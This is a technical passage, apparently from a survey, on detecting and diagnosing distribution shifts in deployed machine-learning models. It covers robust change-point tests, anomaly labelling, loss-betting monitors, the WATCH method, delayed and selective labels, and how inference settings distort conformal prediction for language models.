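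Giving inputs less weight the more unusual they are is a compromise between clipping and deleting outliers. *Sequential change point test in the presence of outliers* (Song, 2020) multiplies each input's contribution by its probability density under the normal model, raised to a power r. With r = 0 all inputs count fully, and a higher r gives outliers less weight. Song recommends values from 0.2 to 0.3, because outliers could still distort the test at 0.1 or below, and the test could miss many real changes at 0.5 or above.

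For normally distributed scores and r = 0.25, an input 2 standard deviations from the average gets 61 per cent of the maximum weight. The weight falls to 14 per cent of the maximum at 4 standard deviations and to about four millionths at 10. A detector that used these weights to track only the average would therefore barely respond to a lasting shift of 10 standard deviations. An owner could run a clipped CUSUM beside it to catch such shifts.

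Bayesian online changepoint detection can also mistake an outlier for a shift. It calculates a probability for each possible time of the last change, and updates these probabilities according to how well the data since then predicted the latest input. An outlier can fit the current segment so badly that a new segment, whose level is still uncertain, becomes more probable.

Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch (2023), in *Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, limit the influence of extreme values on the estimates for each segment. On the Dow Jones share index during the "Twitter flash crash" of April 2013, a brief plunge in prices, the standard method reported three changes and theirs reported none. This test covers only one day of share prices, so it gives little evidence about error rates. Their method also ran more than 10 times as fast as an earlier robust version and,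 unlike the biweight method, quantifies the uncertainty about when the last change happened.

Robustness can also mean tolerating uncertainty about the distributions. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) assumes the owner knows only a set of possible distributions before the change and another set after it. Under certain conditions, one pair of distributions is the hardest to tell apart, and a detector designed for that pair has the shortest possible worst-case delay. Lubenia and Banerjee (2026), in *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Efficient Experiment Design and Unknown Post-Change Model*, extend the idea to a monitor that can take only one of several measurements at a time. A detector designed this way resists outliers only if the set of distributions before the change includes ones that produce them.

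### How contamination limits detection

Even the best detector needs several inputs to recognise an enormous shift if some normal-period inputs can be arbitrarily strange. Tang and colleagues work out how the delay depends on the size of the shift when the contaminated share stays below a ceiling. For moderate shifts, halving the size roughly quadruples the delay. For larger shifts the delay falls more slowly, at a rate that depends on how often normal inputs take extreme values. Beyond a certain size it stops falling. With α for the permitted chance of a false alarm and ε for the ceiling on contamination, the delay then remains of order

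ln(1/α) / ln((1 − ε)/ε).

This is because any strange input, however extreme, might be contamination. With a contamination ceiling of 10 per cent, an extreme input is at most about nine times as probable after a shift as before it, so it can multiply the odds of a shift by no more than that. With a ceiling of 1 per cent, the limit is 99. Raising the ceiling from 1 to 10 per cent therefore roughly doubles the minimum delay for very large shifts.

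Tang and colleagues checked this in simulations with 10 per cent contamination and a change after 600 of 2,400 values. With one type of noise, their detector did no better than chance on shifts of up to 0.03 standard deviations. The delay shortened as shifts grew to some size above one standard deviation, then stayed level for shifts of up to 100,000. The detector compares medians over short windows and a more precise robust average over long ones. Its guarantee on false alarms is lost if the owner sets the contamination ceiling too low.

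Outliers that resemble one another are harder to resist than scattered ones. *Adversarially Robust Change Point Detection* (Li and Yu, 2021) studies contamination by an attacker who wants to hide a change or create a false one. The biweight method found two changes in the original daily air-pollution readings from Beijing between April 2017 and February 2021. After Li and Yu altered some readings to imitate a change on 17 January 2020, the method reported only the false one.

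Their own method, which compares robust averages on either side of each possible change, found the same two changes in both versions. But they also prove that if the normal data may follow any distribution with a given standard deviation, no method can reliably locate changes smaller than a multiple of √ε standard deviations, where ε is the contaminated share of the data. The method analyses a complete record, so its success in Beijing does not show how quickly a live monitor would recognise such an attack.

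### Separate labels for anomalies and bursts

The methods described so far decide only whether a change has occurred. CAPA (Collective And Point Anomalies) also labels the anomalous inputs. Fisch, Eckley and Fearnhead introduced it in *A linear time method for the detection of point and collective anomalies* (2018), where they used it to detect a planet orbiting a distant star. Fisch and colleagues later adapted it to streams.

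CAPA compares three explanations by giving each a penalty score. A normal value scores the square of its distance from the baseline in standard deviations. A point anomaly, meaning a lone strange value, scores a fixed penalty, however extreme it is. A collective anomaly, or burst, scores one larger penalty plus the squared distances of its values from their own average. This version handles changes in the average, and another also covers changes in the spread.

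The invented example below uses a penalty of 12 for a point anomaly, a penalty of 20 for a collective anomaly, and a minimum length of five values.

| Five values in a row | Cost if normal | Cost as five point anomalies | Cost as one collective anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1, 3.8, 4.0, 4.3, 3.9 | 81 | 60 | 20 |
| 4, 9, 5, 13, 7 | 340 | 60 | 71 |

The values in the top row are similar to one another, so CAPA labels them as a single burst. Those in the bottom row are more extreme but scattered, so it labels them as separate anomalies. A clipped CUSUM with a limit of 2 would treat the two rows identically. Fearnhead and Rigaill likewise criticize CUSUM-type tests for not checking whether the values after a supposed change are consistent with one another.

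CAPA assumes that the stream eventually returns to its baseline, so it has no label for a sustained shift. The streaming version sets a maximum length m for a burst, which keeps the computation for each input constant. *anomaly* (2020), which describes software for these methods, says this limit makes it possible to run them on a live stream. If a strong shift lasts longer than m inputs, the detector reports one burst after another. An owner could take an unbroken series of bursts as a sign of a sustained shift.

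The maximum length, m, also determines which weak changes the detector can find. Fisch and colleagues show that m should be at least about λ/μ², where μ is the smallest change of interest in standard deviations and λ is a setting that controls the penalties. The logarithm of the average run length grows like λ/2, so one false alarm in 5 million inputs corresponds to a λ of roughly 31. The invented monitor would then need an m of at least 124 inputs, or about four minutes, to detect a change of half a standard deviation, and about 3,100 inputs, or an hour and a half, to detect a change of a tenth. If m is far too small, the average detection delay becomes almost as long as the wait for a false alarm.

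Fisch and colleagues estimate the baseline from the median and the middle half of all values so far, which single outliers hardly affect. But a long enough shift gradually changes these estimates, and the method may eventually stop labelling the shifted values as anomalous.

### Changes the detector should ignore

Some lasting changes are real but don't matter to the system's owner. Statisticians call these nuisance changes, and they call changes that should trigger an alarm critical changes. *Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of a Nuisance Change* (Lau and Tay, 2019) uses a machine bearing as an example. When the machine goes from idle to active, the vibration readings change, but only a failing bearing should raise an alarm. A fault also produces different readings depending on whether the machine is idle or active.

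Their model therefore has four distributions, one for each combination of a healthy or faulty bearing and an idle or active machine. The detector calculates how well a fault explains the recent readings and divides this by how well the best fault-free explanation does. The fault-free explanation may include a change from idle to active at any point in the window. The detector raises an alarm only if a fault explains the readings much better.

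In an invented example, a bearing's readings average 0 when it is healthy and idle, 3 when healthy and active, 1 when faulty and idle, and 5 when faulty and active, all with a standard deviation of 1. A CUSUM detector based only on the two idle distributions adds 2.5 units of evidence for a fault with each reading of 3. With a threshold of 15, it raises a false alarm six readings after the machine becomes active. Lau and Tay's test includes the healthy active state, whose average matches these readings, so each one counts against a fault. If the readings instead rise to 5, each adds 2 units of evidence for a fault, and the alarm comes after eight readings.

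The test cannot detect a fault whose readings match those of a healthy state. If the faulty idle bearing also gave readings around 3, no analysis of the readings alone could distinguish it from a healthy active one. In Lau and Tay's analysis, the guaranteed delay depends on the most similar pair of healthy and faulty distributions.

A simpler approach is to detect the change from idle to active and then look for faults with a second detector. In simulations, this took longer than Lau and Tay's test to detect faults at comparable false-alarm rates, because a mistake by the activity detector leaves the fault detector using the wrong baseline. But Lau and Tay's test allows only one nuisance change, which the owner must describe beforehand. The owner of the invented classifier might be able to describe weekend traffic, but could not list every harmless change in advance.

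### What a count of flags can show

An owner without such detailed models can start by counting flags. Suppose the invented monitor flags 1 per cent of inputs in normal operation. A window of 1,000 inputs, which covers about 29 minutes, then contains 10 flags on average. If flags are independent, the standard deviation is

√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.1.

A window with 25 flags is therefore almost five standard deviations above average. Chance alone would produce 25 or more flags in about one window in 24,000, or once in 16 months at 50 windows a day. A bell curve would put the figure at about one in a million, because it underestimates the chance of very high counts.

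False alarms will come more often than once every 16 months if the owner recalculates the count after every input instead of once per window. In *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020) ran simulations, each with 81 tests on a growing sample from an unchanged distribution. Each test had a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, but 23 per cent of the simulations produced at least one false alarm. With 81 independent tests, the figure would be over 98 per cent.

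The calculation also fails if flags arrive in groups. Suppose each unusual event produces five similar flagged inputs, and the usual 10 flags per window come from an average of two events. The standard deviation is then about 7, and about one window in 19 has 25 or more flags. Before reacting to a high count, the operator should check whether the flagged inputs are copies of one picture or retries of the same request.

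The sources of the flags help to locate the change. Suppose the inputs come equally from 20 cameras, each sending 50 per window and normally receiving one flag every two windows. If 16 of the 25 flags come from one camera, the other 19 have nine between them, close to the 9.5 expected, so the operator should examine that one camera. If most cameras have one or two flags each, a single faulty camera cannot explain the rise, but fog or a software update that affects all the pictures might.

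A problem in one source can be hard to see in the total. Five flags from a single camera are 10 times its usual number, but they raise the expected total only from 10 to 14.5, which is less than one and a half standard deviations. Counting flags for each camera would reveal the problem, but with 20 cameras and 50 windows a day, at least one camera would reach five flags by chance about once a week. Monitoring every camera separately therefore requires a stricter threshold for each.

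Successive windows show whether the rise lasts. Counts of 25, 11, 9 and 10 suggest a burst, and counts of 25, 24, 27 and 23 suggest a sustained shift. Counts of 16, 17, 15 and 18 are less obvious, since none is more than 2.6 standard deviations above average, but their total is 66 flags where 40 would be normal, a difference of more than four standard deviations. Running CUSUM on the counts would detect a small, steady rise like this.

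The window after the rise is often enough to tell a burst from a sustained shift. If the flag rate has risen to 2.5 per cent and stays there, the next window will contain about 25 flags, give or take five. If the burst is over, the next window will contain about 10, give or take three. Calling the rise a shift when the next window has at least 17 flags gives the wrong answer about 3 to 4 per cent of the time in either case. But a burst may last into the next window, and flag counts can't show when it will end.

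Ackerman and colleagues built test streams that illustrate this limit. They trained a classifier on nine of the ten handwritten digits and later mixed in pictures of the missing digit. In some streams the new digit stayed, and in others it disappeared after 300 inputs. An alarm during those 300 inputs could not indicate whether a change of a given strength would last.

### A decision table

The table combines four observations. Persistence is how long the strange inputs continue, and spread is how many sources they come from. Distances between the inputs' features can measure their mutual similarity. A return to baseline means later inputs again resemble the original reference set.

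| Persistence | Spread | Mutual similarity | Return to baseline | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single inputs, far apart | Any | Low | Immediately | Isolated anomalies |
| One run | One source | High or low | Yes | Burst from a local fault or a single sender |
| One run | Many sources | High | Yes | Burst with a common cause |
| Several runs | Any | High | Between runs | Recurring bursts, or a sustained shift if they have become more frequent |
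| Continues | One source | High or low | No | Sustained shift in that source |
| Continues | Many sources | High | No | Sustained shift caused by a new kind of input |
| Continues | Many sources | Low | No | Broad sustained shift, or a reference set that never matched the stream |

The owner has to decide how long a run of anomalous inputs must last before it counts as a sustained shift. If the threshold is 2,000 inputs, a harmless burst of 3,000 will be classed as a sustained shift, and a real change that lasts only 1,500 will be classed as a burst. A cautious operator can take provisional steps, such as sending the affected inputs to a person for review, while waiting to see whether the stream returns to normal.

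At first, a gradual shift looks like isolated anomalies. Comparing several weeks of data can reveal a rise in the flag rate, provided the owner does not update the reference set during that time.

High similarity can also be misleading. An attacker can send many similar inputs through many accounts to imitate a sustained shift, as Li and Yu's altered pollution record suggests. Inputs with different causes may happen to have similar features.

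If the monitor keeps learning from new inputs, a sustained shift may look like a burst that has ended, because anomaly scores return to baseline once the shifted inputs count as normal. The operator can check for this by scoring the latest inputs against a frozen copy of the original reference set.

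## Deciding whether a shift harms the model

A lasting shift may need no action. If the model's error rate stays within the owner's tolerance, an alarm wastes staff time and may lead to needless retraining. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on clean pictures of handwritten digits, then distorted the pictures and counted a rise of 10 percentage points in the error rate as harmful. Only moving the digits within the frame was consistently harmful, although to a person that is arguably the mildest change. Motion blur and zigzag lines drawn across the digits were easy to see but not consistently harmful.

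Harm also depends on how cautious the model's output is. In a second experiment, the model gave a set of possible labels for each photograph, and the target was for the set to miss the right label at most 10 per cent of the time. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, only the densest of three levels of fog was consistently harmful. When Podkopaev and Ramdas tightened the target to 5 per cent, the model gave larger sets and fog did less harm.

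### Why a shift alarm does not measure harm

Podkopaev and Ramdas also tested whether conformal test martingales can tell harmful shifts from benign ones. They simulated a classifier for two overlapping classes, one of which made up 25 per cent of the original data. By their formula, the classifier's error rate is about 13 per cent on the original data and rises as the smaller class becomes more common.

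They then simulated two slow drifts, raising the share of the class in steps of 5 percentage points, from 10 to 45 per cent in the first and from 50 to 85 per cent in the second. The average error rate works out at about 13 per cent in the first stream, the same as originally, and 24 per cent in the second. In 50 runs of each, the martingales behaved much the same for the benign drift as for the harmful one.

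This happened because the martingale compares each input with earlier ones from the same stream, and both streams moved equally far from their starting points. When a stream was in a harmful state from the first input, the martingales did not grow, because nothing changed. A lack of labels does not explain the result, since the scores used the true labels and reflected how well the classifier predicted them.

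A fixed reference set, like the one Shaer and colleagues use, could reveal a stream that was bad from the start, but a martingale built on it would still react to benign changes. The experiment covers only one betting strategy and one simulated classifier. The problem is general, though, because a test for any change doesn't account for the owner's tolerance.

### Betting on the model's losses

With labels, a monitor can bet directly on the model's losses. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, develop such a monitor for any loss z between 0 and 1. For a classifier, z can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If r is the highest average loss the owner tolerates, a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets b on each loss has

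W_t = (1 + b₁(z₁ − r)) × (1 + b₂(z₂ − r)) × … × (1 + b_t(z_t − r))

after t labelled inputs.

If the expected loss given the past is at most r, then z − r averages at most zero, so any nonnegative bet placed in advance multiplies the wealth by a factor that averages at most 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ. The bet must stay below 1/r so that a loss of 0 cannot make the wealth negative.

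The chance of a false alarm stays below δ as long as the expected loss never exceeds r, however the inputs change. This guarantee does not require the losses to be independent or exchangeable.

Suppose r is 0.1 and the gambler always bets 2. Each error then multiplies the wealth by 2.8, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.8. If the true error rate is 30 per cent, the logarithm of the wealth grows by an average of

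0.3 ln 2.8 + 0.7 ln 0.8 ≈ 0.153

per input, so the wealth reaches 100 after about 30 labelled inputs. If the error rate is 15 per cent, the average logarithm is −0.035. The wealth typically shrinks by about 3.5 per cent per input, even though the error rate is above the limit, because errors are too rare to make up for the 20 per cent lost on each correct answer.

The bet therefore has to adapt to the size of the violation. For a loss of 0 or 1 and a true error rate of p, the best constant bet is

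b = (p − r) / (r(1 − r)),

which is about 2.2 at an error rate of 30 per cent and 0.56 at 15 per cent. With the smaller bet, the gambler detects the 15 per cent error rate after about 380 labelled inputs.

The gambler does not know p, so Timans and colleagues set the bet from the mean m and variance v of past losses:

b = (m − r) / (v + (m − r)²),

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1/(2r). Once m and v have settled, this gives a bet of 0.38 at an error rate of 15 per cent and detects it after about 410 inputs. At 30 per cent the formula is more cautious than it needs to be, and detection takes about 44 inputs instead of 30.

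While m is below r, the bet is zero and the wealth does not shrink. But a long normal period keeps m low even after a shift. Suppose the invented classifier has made 10,000 labelled predictions with an error rate of 4 per cent, the limit is 5 per cent, and the error rate jumps to 10 per cent. If m is the average over all past losses, it passes 5 per cent only after another 2,000 inputs, and the monitor places no bets until then. Calculating m from a window of recent losses shortens this wait.

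Podkopaev and Ramdas address another difficulty, which is that the owner knows the original risk only from a limited sample. They calculate an upper confidence limit U for the original risk and, after each new label, a lower confidence limit L_t for the current one. Their test raises an alarm when

L_t > U + ε,

where ε is the tolerance. If both limits are right, an alarm means that the risk really has risen by more than ε.

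The confidence limit on the original risk, U, makes small rises in risk harder to detect. In one of their simulations, with 1,000 held-out inputs, U was about 2.5 percentage points above the estimated risk. With the same margin, the hypothetical classifier's error rate would have to exceed 7.5 per cent before an alarm became likely, although its owner tolerates only 5 per cent. A larger held-out sample would reduce the margin.

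When the new distribution keeps changing, their test tracks the average risk since monitoring began. Like m, this average responds slowly to a shift that follows a long normal period. Timans and colleagues instead test whether the expected loss exceeds the limit at any moment.

### Monitoring an outlier detector's thresholds

An outlier detector is also a model, and a shift can make its threshold unsuitable. Timans and colleagues ran a separate loss monitor for each of about 100 possible thresholds and removed a threshold from the usable set when its monitor raised an alarm. If no threshold remains, the owner has to update the detector itself.

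Their detector used an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and flagged a picture when the classifier spread its probability over many classes. The outliers were photographs of house numbers. The loss was 1 if the detector flagged a normal picture or missed an outlier, and the limit on the average loss was 10 per cent. In the main experiment, the share of outliers rose by 5 percentage points every 200 steps.

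A threshold can become unsuitable when the share of outliers changes. Suppose a threshold flags 2 per cent of normal pictures and misses 40 per cent of outliers. Its total error rate is 2 per cent when there are no outliers and rises above 10 per cent once they make up more than about 21 per cent of the stream, even though its error rate for each kind of picture has not changed. A lower threshold misses fewer outliers but flags more normal pictures, so its total error rate may be too high at first but acceptable once outliers are more common.

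Timans and colleagues compared the betting monitor with a simple rule that rejects a threshold once its average observed loss exceeds 10 per cent. They allowed a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent for each threshold. The table shows results for one labelled picture per step, averaged over all thresholds and 50 runs.

| Losses used | Delay, simple rule | Thresholds with too many false alarms, simple rule | Delay, betting monitor | Thresholds with too many false alarms, betting monitor |
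|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 408 steps | 4% | 563 steps | 0% |
| Last 200 | 180 steps | 4% | 355 steps | 0% |
| Last 50 | 77 steps | 71% | 349 steps | 0% |
| Last 10 | 37 steps | 73% | 394 steps | 0% |

The simple rule looks faster partly because false alarms count as negative delays and lower its average delay. Among the methods with a false-alarm guarantee, the betting monitor was the fastest. With all past losses, a version that added up the bets instead of multiplying them took 694 steps, and one similar to Podkopaev and Ramdas's test took 807.

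With a 50-step window, labelling ten pictures per step instead of one reduced the betting monitor's delay from 349 steps to 176. But this took about 1,760 labels instead of 349, so an owner who pays for each label might prefer the slower version.

When there were no outliers, most thresholds remained usable throughout. When the stream changed abruptly to outliers only, the monitors quickly rejected all the thresholds. Timans and colleagues also tested the monitor on models for satellite images and ship turbines, where gradual changes in land use and equipment wear caused the shifts. It again had the shortest delays of the methods with a guarantee.

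The guarantee applies to each threshold separately. With 100 thresholds and a 10 per cent limit for each, several false alarms are possible even if every threshold is acceptable. The guarantee also does not cover an owner who keeps switching to whichever threshold currently looks best.

Total error is a poor measure when anomalies are rare. In the invented stream, a detector that never flags anything has an error rate of 0.1 per cent, so it would pass this test indefinitely. The owner could instead set separate limits for missed anomalies and false flags, but a monitor for missed anomalies would have at most 50 relevant labels a day.

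### Adapting to mild shifts with WATCH

A loss monitor can show that the model has become less accurate, but not why. Prinster and colleagues designed WATCH to adapt to mild covariate shifts and to identify the kind of shift when it cannot adapt. Their example is a model that predicts a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A shift to somewhat younger patients may be harmless if the training data included many young people. Much older patients may fall outside the range of the training data. A new microbe that is especially dangerous to children changes the relation between age and risk.

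WATCH scores each labelled input by the model's error and ranks the score among stored ones, like an ordinary conformal martingale. The difference is that it can give the stored scores unequal weights. If f(x) is the old density of an input and g(x) the new one, the stored score for x gets a weight proportional to

w(x) = g(x) / f(x).

Giving more weight to inputs that have become more common makes the stored scores approximate those the new stream would produce if only the mix of inputs had changed.

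Suppose half of the stored patients are young, and large prediction errors occur for 2 per cent of young patients and 20 per cent of old ones. Large errors then make up 11 per cent of the stored scores. If 80 per cent of new patients are young, the share should fall to 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.6 per cent. An ordinary martingale can grow in response to this improvement and raise an alarm. Weighting the stored scores by 1.6 for young patients and 0.4 for old ones lowers their share of large errors to 5.6 per cent too, so the p-values stay uniform and the martingale does not grow.

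WATCH estimates the weights by training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of old and new inputs and gives an input three-to-one odds of being new, inputs like it have become about three times as common. WATCH keeps updating the classifier as inputs arrive.

A second martingale, based only on each input's distances from earlier inputs, determines when reweighting begins. It also helps identify the shift, as the table shows.

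| Inputs-only monitor | Weighted monitor | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| No change detected | No alarm | No shift found |
| Change detected | No alarm | Covariate shift to which WATCH has adapted |
| Change detected | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme for WATCH to adapt to |
| No change detected | Alarm | Concept shift |

The diagnosis can be wrong when the inputs and their relation to the labels change together, as in Podkopaev and Ramdas's flu example. Both monitors would react, and the rule would report an extreme covariate shift. The rule also mistakenly reports a concept shift when a covariate shift is too subtle for the inputs-only monitor but still increases the errors.

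A poor estimate of the weights can also cause an alarm. In one simulation, WATCH raised an alarm when it estimated the weights with logistic regression, which could not separate the old and new inputs because no straight boundary divided them. WATCH adapted to the same shift when it used a neural network instead. Whether a shift is too extreme for WATCH therefore depends on the classifier as well as the shift.

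The weighted monitor also has no tolerance like ε. Its null hypothesis is that the weighted p-values are exactly uniform, and both errors and unnecessarily wide prediction intervals can violate it. An alarm means that WATCH failed to account for the shift, so the owner still has to compare the error rate with the stated limit.

Prinster and colleagues tested adaptation on MEPS, a medical survey, introducing a benign covariate shift after 500 inputs. The model's prediction intervals were meant to contain the true value 90 per cent of the time, and after the shift they did so more often. The ordinary martingale still raised an alarm, while WATCH raised none and narrowed the intervals, keeping to the 90 per cent target. On CIFAR-10 images with excess brightness, WATCH raised an alarm only at the strongest of three shifts, which affected 70 per cent of the images, while the ordinary martingale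 raised one even at the mildest.

### How quickly WATCH detects concept shifts

Prinster and colleagues then compared WATCH with the tests of Podkopaev and Ramdas on harmful concept shifts in three data sets. The shifts began 100 inputs after deployment. The table shows the average detection delay over 200 runs, measured in labelled inputs. The first two columns of figures are for a 1 per cent limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm, and the last two are for an average run length of 20,000 inputs.

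| Data set | WATCH, 1% limit | Podkopaev and Ramdas, 1% limit | WATCH, run length | Podkopaev and Ramdas, run length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEPS | 115.8 | 536.6 | 102.1 | 111.3 |
| Bike sharing | 190.0 | 602.5 | 155.6 | 154.3 |
| Superconductors | 173.2 | 802.9 | 142.8 | 192.9 |

With the stricter limit, WATCH was more than three times as fast on every data set. With the average run length, its advantage was small on MEPS and absent on bike sharing. It still needed far less computation, because the other method's computation grows with the square of the number of inputs. In a timing test on MEPS, WATCH took 0.73 seconds and the other method took 82.

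A likely reason for the martingales' speed is that they use the size of each error, while the other tests record only whether the true value fell outside the prediction interval. Reweighting does not explain the speed, since an ordinary martingale took 114.8 inputs on MEPS under the stricter limit. The other tests ran with a tolerance of zero, so the comparison does not measure how well either method ignores small, acceptable rises in risk. All the shifts came early, so it also gives little evidence about late shifts, which are the hardest for a martingale to detect.

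The first four versions of the WATCH paper stated its main theorem too broadly. The theorem is that weighted p-values are independent and uniform under the null hypothesis, but Prinster and colleagues later found a counterexample with three observations. A gambler who knew the pattern could gain an average of 8.3 per cent on a bet even though the null hypothesis was true. Under the corrected theorem's condition, each input may depend on which values came before it but not on their order. Independent inputs, which WATCH's null hypothesis assumes, meet this condition.

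In practice, WATCH stops adding to the stored scores once reweighting begins, which leaves a separate gap in its guarantee. The later p-values all depend on the same fixed set, so the theorem directly covers only the first of them. Extending the guarantee to the rest requires either a fresh set of stored scores for every input or the assumption that the stored scores match the true distribution exactly. With a small set, sampling error could cause false alarms, the problem that Shaer and colleagues' penalty on each bet is meant to solve.

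### What unlabelled inputs can reveal about errors

Without new labels, an owner can estimate the error rate only by assuming something about those labels. The simplest estimate uses the model's confidence. If a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy at every level, so that it is right on 93 per cent of the inputs to which it gives a confidence of 0.93, its expected error rate is 1 minus its average confidence. A fall in average confidence from 0.96 to 0.93 would then mean a rise in the error rate from 4 to 7 per cent. But this match was measured on old data and may not hold after a shift. For example, the estimate would be too low if a classifier of cats and dogs received pictures of aeroplanes and confidently labelled them as cats.

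Reweighting allows a different estimate. If only the mix of inputs has changed, then

R_T = average of w(x) × loss over the old labelled data,

where R_T is the new risk. Suppose the invented classifier errs on 3 per cent of clear pictures and 23 per cent of foggy ones. With 5 per cent fog, its error rate is 4 per cent. If fog rises to 25 per cent of the stream, the estimate becomes 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 23 = 8 per cent. The shift is therefore harmful, and the owner can tell this without a single new label.

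The estimate is reliable only if the old data include enough of the inputs that have become common. With 1,000 old labelled pictures, only 50 would be foggy, and the estimated error rate of 8 per cent would have a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. If the old data contained no fog, no weighting could correct the estimate. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that guarantees for training with such weights also typically become useless if the old data do not cover the new inputs.

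Some versions of the sequential tests need no labels. Prinster and colleagues cite *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou and colleagues, 2024), which adapts Podkopaev and Ramdas's approach by estimating the missing labels. Timans and colleagues cite a method by Bar and colleagues (2024) that detects covariate shift from the entropy of the model's predictions. This entropy method responds to changes in the model's uncertainty, which may or may not accompany changes in its accuracy.

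Like any monitor without labels, these methods cannot detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged. If a method has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, it also has a 1 per cent chance of raising an alarm during such a shift, because it receives the same data with or without the shift. In the WATCH experiments, the inputs-only monitor stayed low during the concept shift on MEPS, while the monitor with labels raised an alarm.

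A few labels can correct a label-free estimate. The owner labels a random sample of inputs, subtracts the average estimated loss on that sample from the average true loss, and adds the difference to the average estimated loss for the whole stream. Suppose the estimated error rate is 8 per cent for a day's 50,000 inputs. Reviewers label a random 500 of them and find errors on 10 per cent, where the estimate for those 500 was 8.2 per cent. The corrected estimate is 8 + (10 − 8.2) = 9.8 per cent. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* builds on this idea. The correction needs fewer labels when the estimated losses match the true ones more closely.

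### Late labels and selective labels

Timans and colleagues assume that each label arrives before the next input. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow labels to arrive late or for only some inputs, but errors still accumulate during the delay. Suppose the invented classifier's error rate jumps from 4 to 8 per cent, its limit is 5 per cent and labels take 30 days. A loss monitor with a well-chosen bet needs about 570 labels to reach a wealth of 100, which is 16 minutes of traffic. But the first label for an input received after the shift takes 30 days to arrive, and by then the model has made about 60,000 more errors than it normally would.

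If people can work out the correct answer by looking at the input, the owner can have them label a random sample immediately. At 500 labels a day, the monitor would detect this shift in a little over a day. This could work for pictures of vehicles in fog, but not for loan applications, because nobody can tell from an application whether the applicant will repay.

The measured error rate can also be distorted when some labels arrive sooner than others. A customer may report a fraudulent payment within days, but a bank may wait weeks without a complaint before treating a payment as genuine. The first labels for a day's payments are therefore mostly fraud, which makes missed fraud look far more common than it is. The bank can avoid this by waiting to calculate the error rate until customers have had the same amount of time to report fraud on all of that day's payments.

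Selective labelling biases the estimated error rate, and waiting for more labels does not remove the bias. Suppose the classifier errs on 20 per cent of flagged inputs, but its overall error rate is a normal 4 per cent. If reviewers label only flagged inputs, a loss monitor with a 5 per cent limit will soon raise an alarm, although nothing has changed. If they label only inputs on which the model is confident, the monitor will miss a harmful shift among the others.

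The owner can correct for selection when every input has a known, non-zero chance of getting a label. For example, reviewers could label all 500 flagged inputs and a random 1 per cent of the other 49,500. Each error in the random sample counts 100 times, because it represents 100 inputs. The estimated error rate is correct on average, but a single day's estimate has a standard error of almost 0.9 percentage points, so detecting a small rise takes several days.

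This correction cannot cover a lender's rejected applicants, because they have no chance of producing a label. To measure the model's errors on them, the lender would have to accept a few of them at random and bear the losses from those who do not repay.

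## Finding the cause and deciding whether to update the baseline

The right response to a harmful shift depends on its cause. Retraining may help if the model's users have changed, but if a broken camera is blurring the pictures, retraining won't fix the camera and may lead the model to treat blurred pictures as normal. The operator therefore has to find the cause before changing the model or the reference set.

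### Four causes of the same alarm

Suppose the example classifier's anomaly scores rise overnight and stay high. The population may have changed, for example because a new hospital started sending scans. A sensor or data pipeline may have broken, or an attacker may be deliberately sending strange inputs. An engineer may also have changed the serving system (the software and settings that run the model), so that the same inputs now get different scores.

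| Cause | Check | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the serving system | Run stored inputs through the live system again and compare their new scores with the old ones | Undo the change, or collect new reference scores |
| Broken sensor or pipeline | Compare the model's inputs with the raw data, a second sensor and the logs of failed or late transfers | Repair the fault |
| Attack | Find out who sends the strange inputs, and whether they change when the operator blocks a sender or moves the threshold | Block the sender and keep the inputs out of the training data |
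| Change in the population | Look for an outside event that explains the shift, and for signs of it in records that do not pass through the same pipeline | Update the reference, and retrain if the shift is harmful |

Replaying stored inputs is a good first step because it takes little effort and the inputs cannot have changed. If the new scores match the old ones, within the system's normal random variation, the operator can rule out every part of the system that the replay covers. Replaying stored features tests only the model and its settings. Replaying the raw inputs also tests the code that turns them into features, but not the live sensor.

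Evidence for a population change is usually less direct, because valid new data and faulty data can look the same. The checks also have to allow for two causes at once, such as a pipeline failure during a holiday rush.

### When a setting changes the scores

Operators of language models often quantize them to save memory, storing the model's numbers with fewer bits, or change the temperature to adjust the output. Temperature divides the logits before softmax, so a low temperature makes the model look more confident.

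Suppose an input has logits of 3, 1 and 0 for three possible answers, and its anomaly score is 1 minus the largest probability. The score is 0.37 at a temperature of 2, 0.16 at 1 and 0.02 at 0.5. If the reference scores were computed at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 makes this input look far more ordinary.

Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, measured how changing a model's inference settings affects conformal prediction sets. Each set contains possible answers and should include the right one a stated share of the time, in this case 90 per cent. The threshold for including an answer comes from stored scores, so a change of settings can invalidate it. Doula and Mühlhäuser tested eight small language models on four data sets with fixed answer options, using 12 combinations of quantization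 and temperature.

Coverage, the share of prediction sets that include the right answer, fell most on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, when the models ran with 4-bit quantization at a temperature of 0.5. With stored scores from the same settings, coverage was 90.2 per cent. With scores from the other 11 combinations of settings, it averaged 63.9 per cent and fell as low as 50.8 per cent. On average, the threshold excluded about 36 per cent of right answers as too unusual, instead of the intended 10 per cent, even though the questions were the same.

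A fixed correction would not solve the problem because the effect varied with the model and the data. On CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of everyday reasoning questions, the average with mismatched settings was 82.7 per cent, and some other mismatches made the sets too inclusive. Pooling the stored scores from all 12 combinations gave only 68.6 per cent on MMLU-Pro. Using the most inclusive of the 12 thresholds restored the 90 per cent rate in nearly every case but made the sets larger. A similarly cautious threshold in an anomaly monitor would miss more anomalies.

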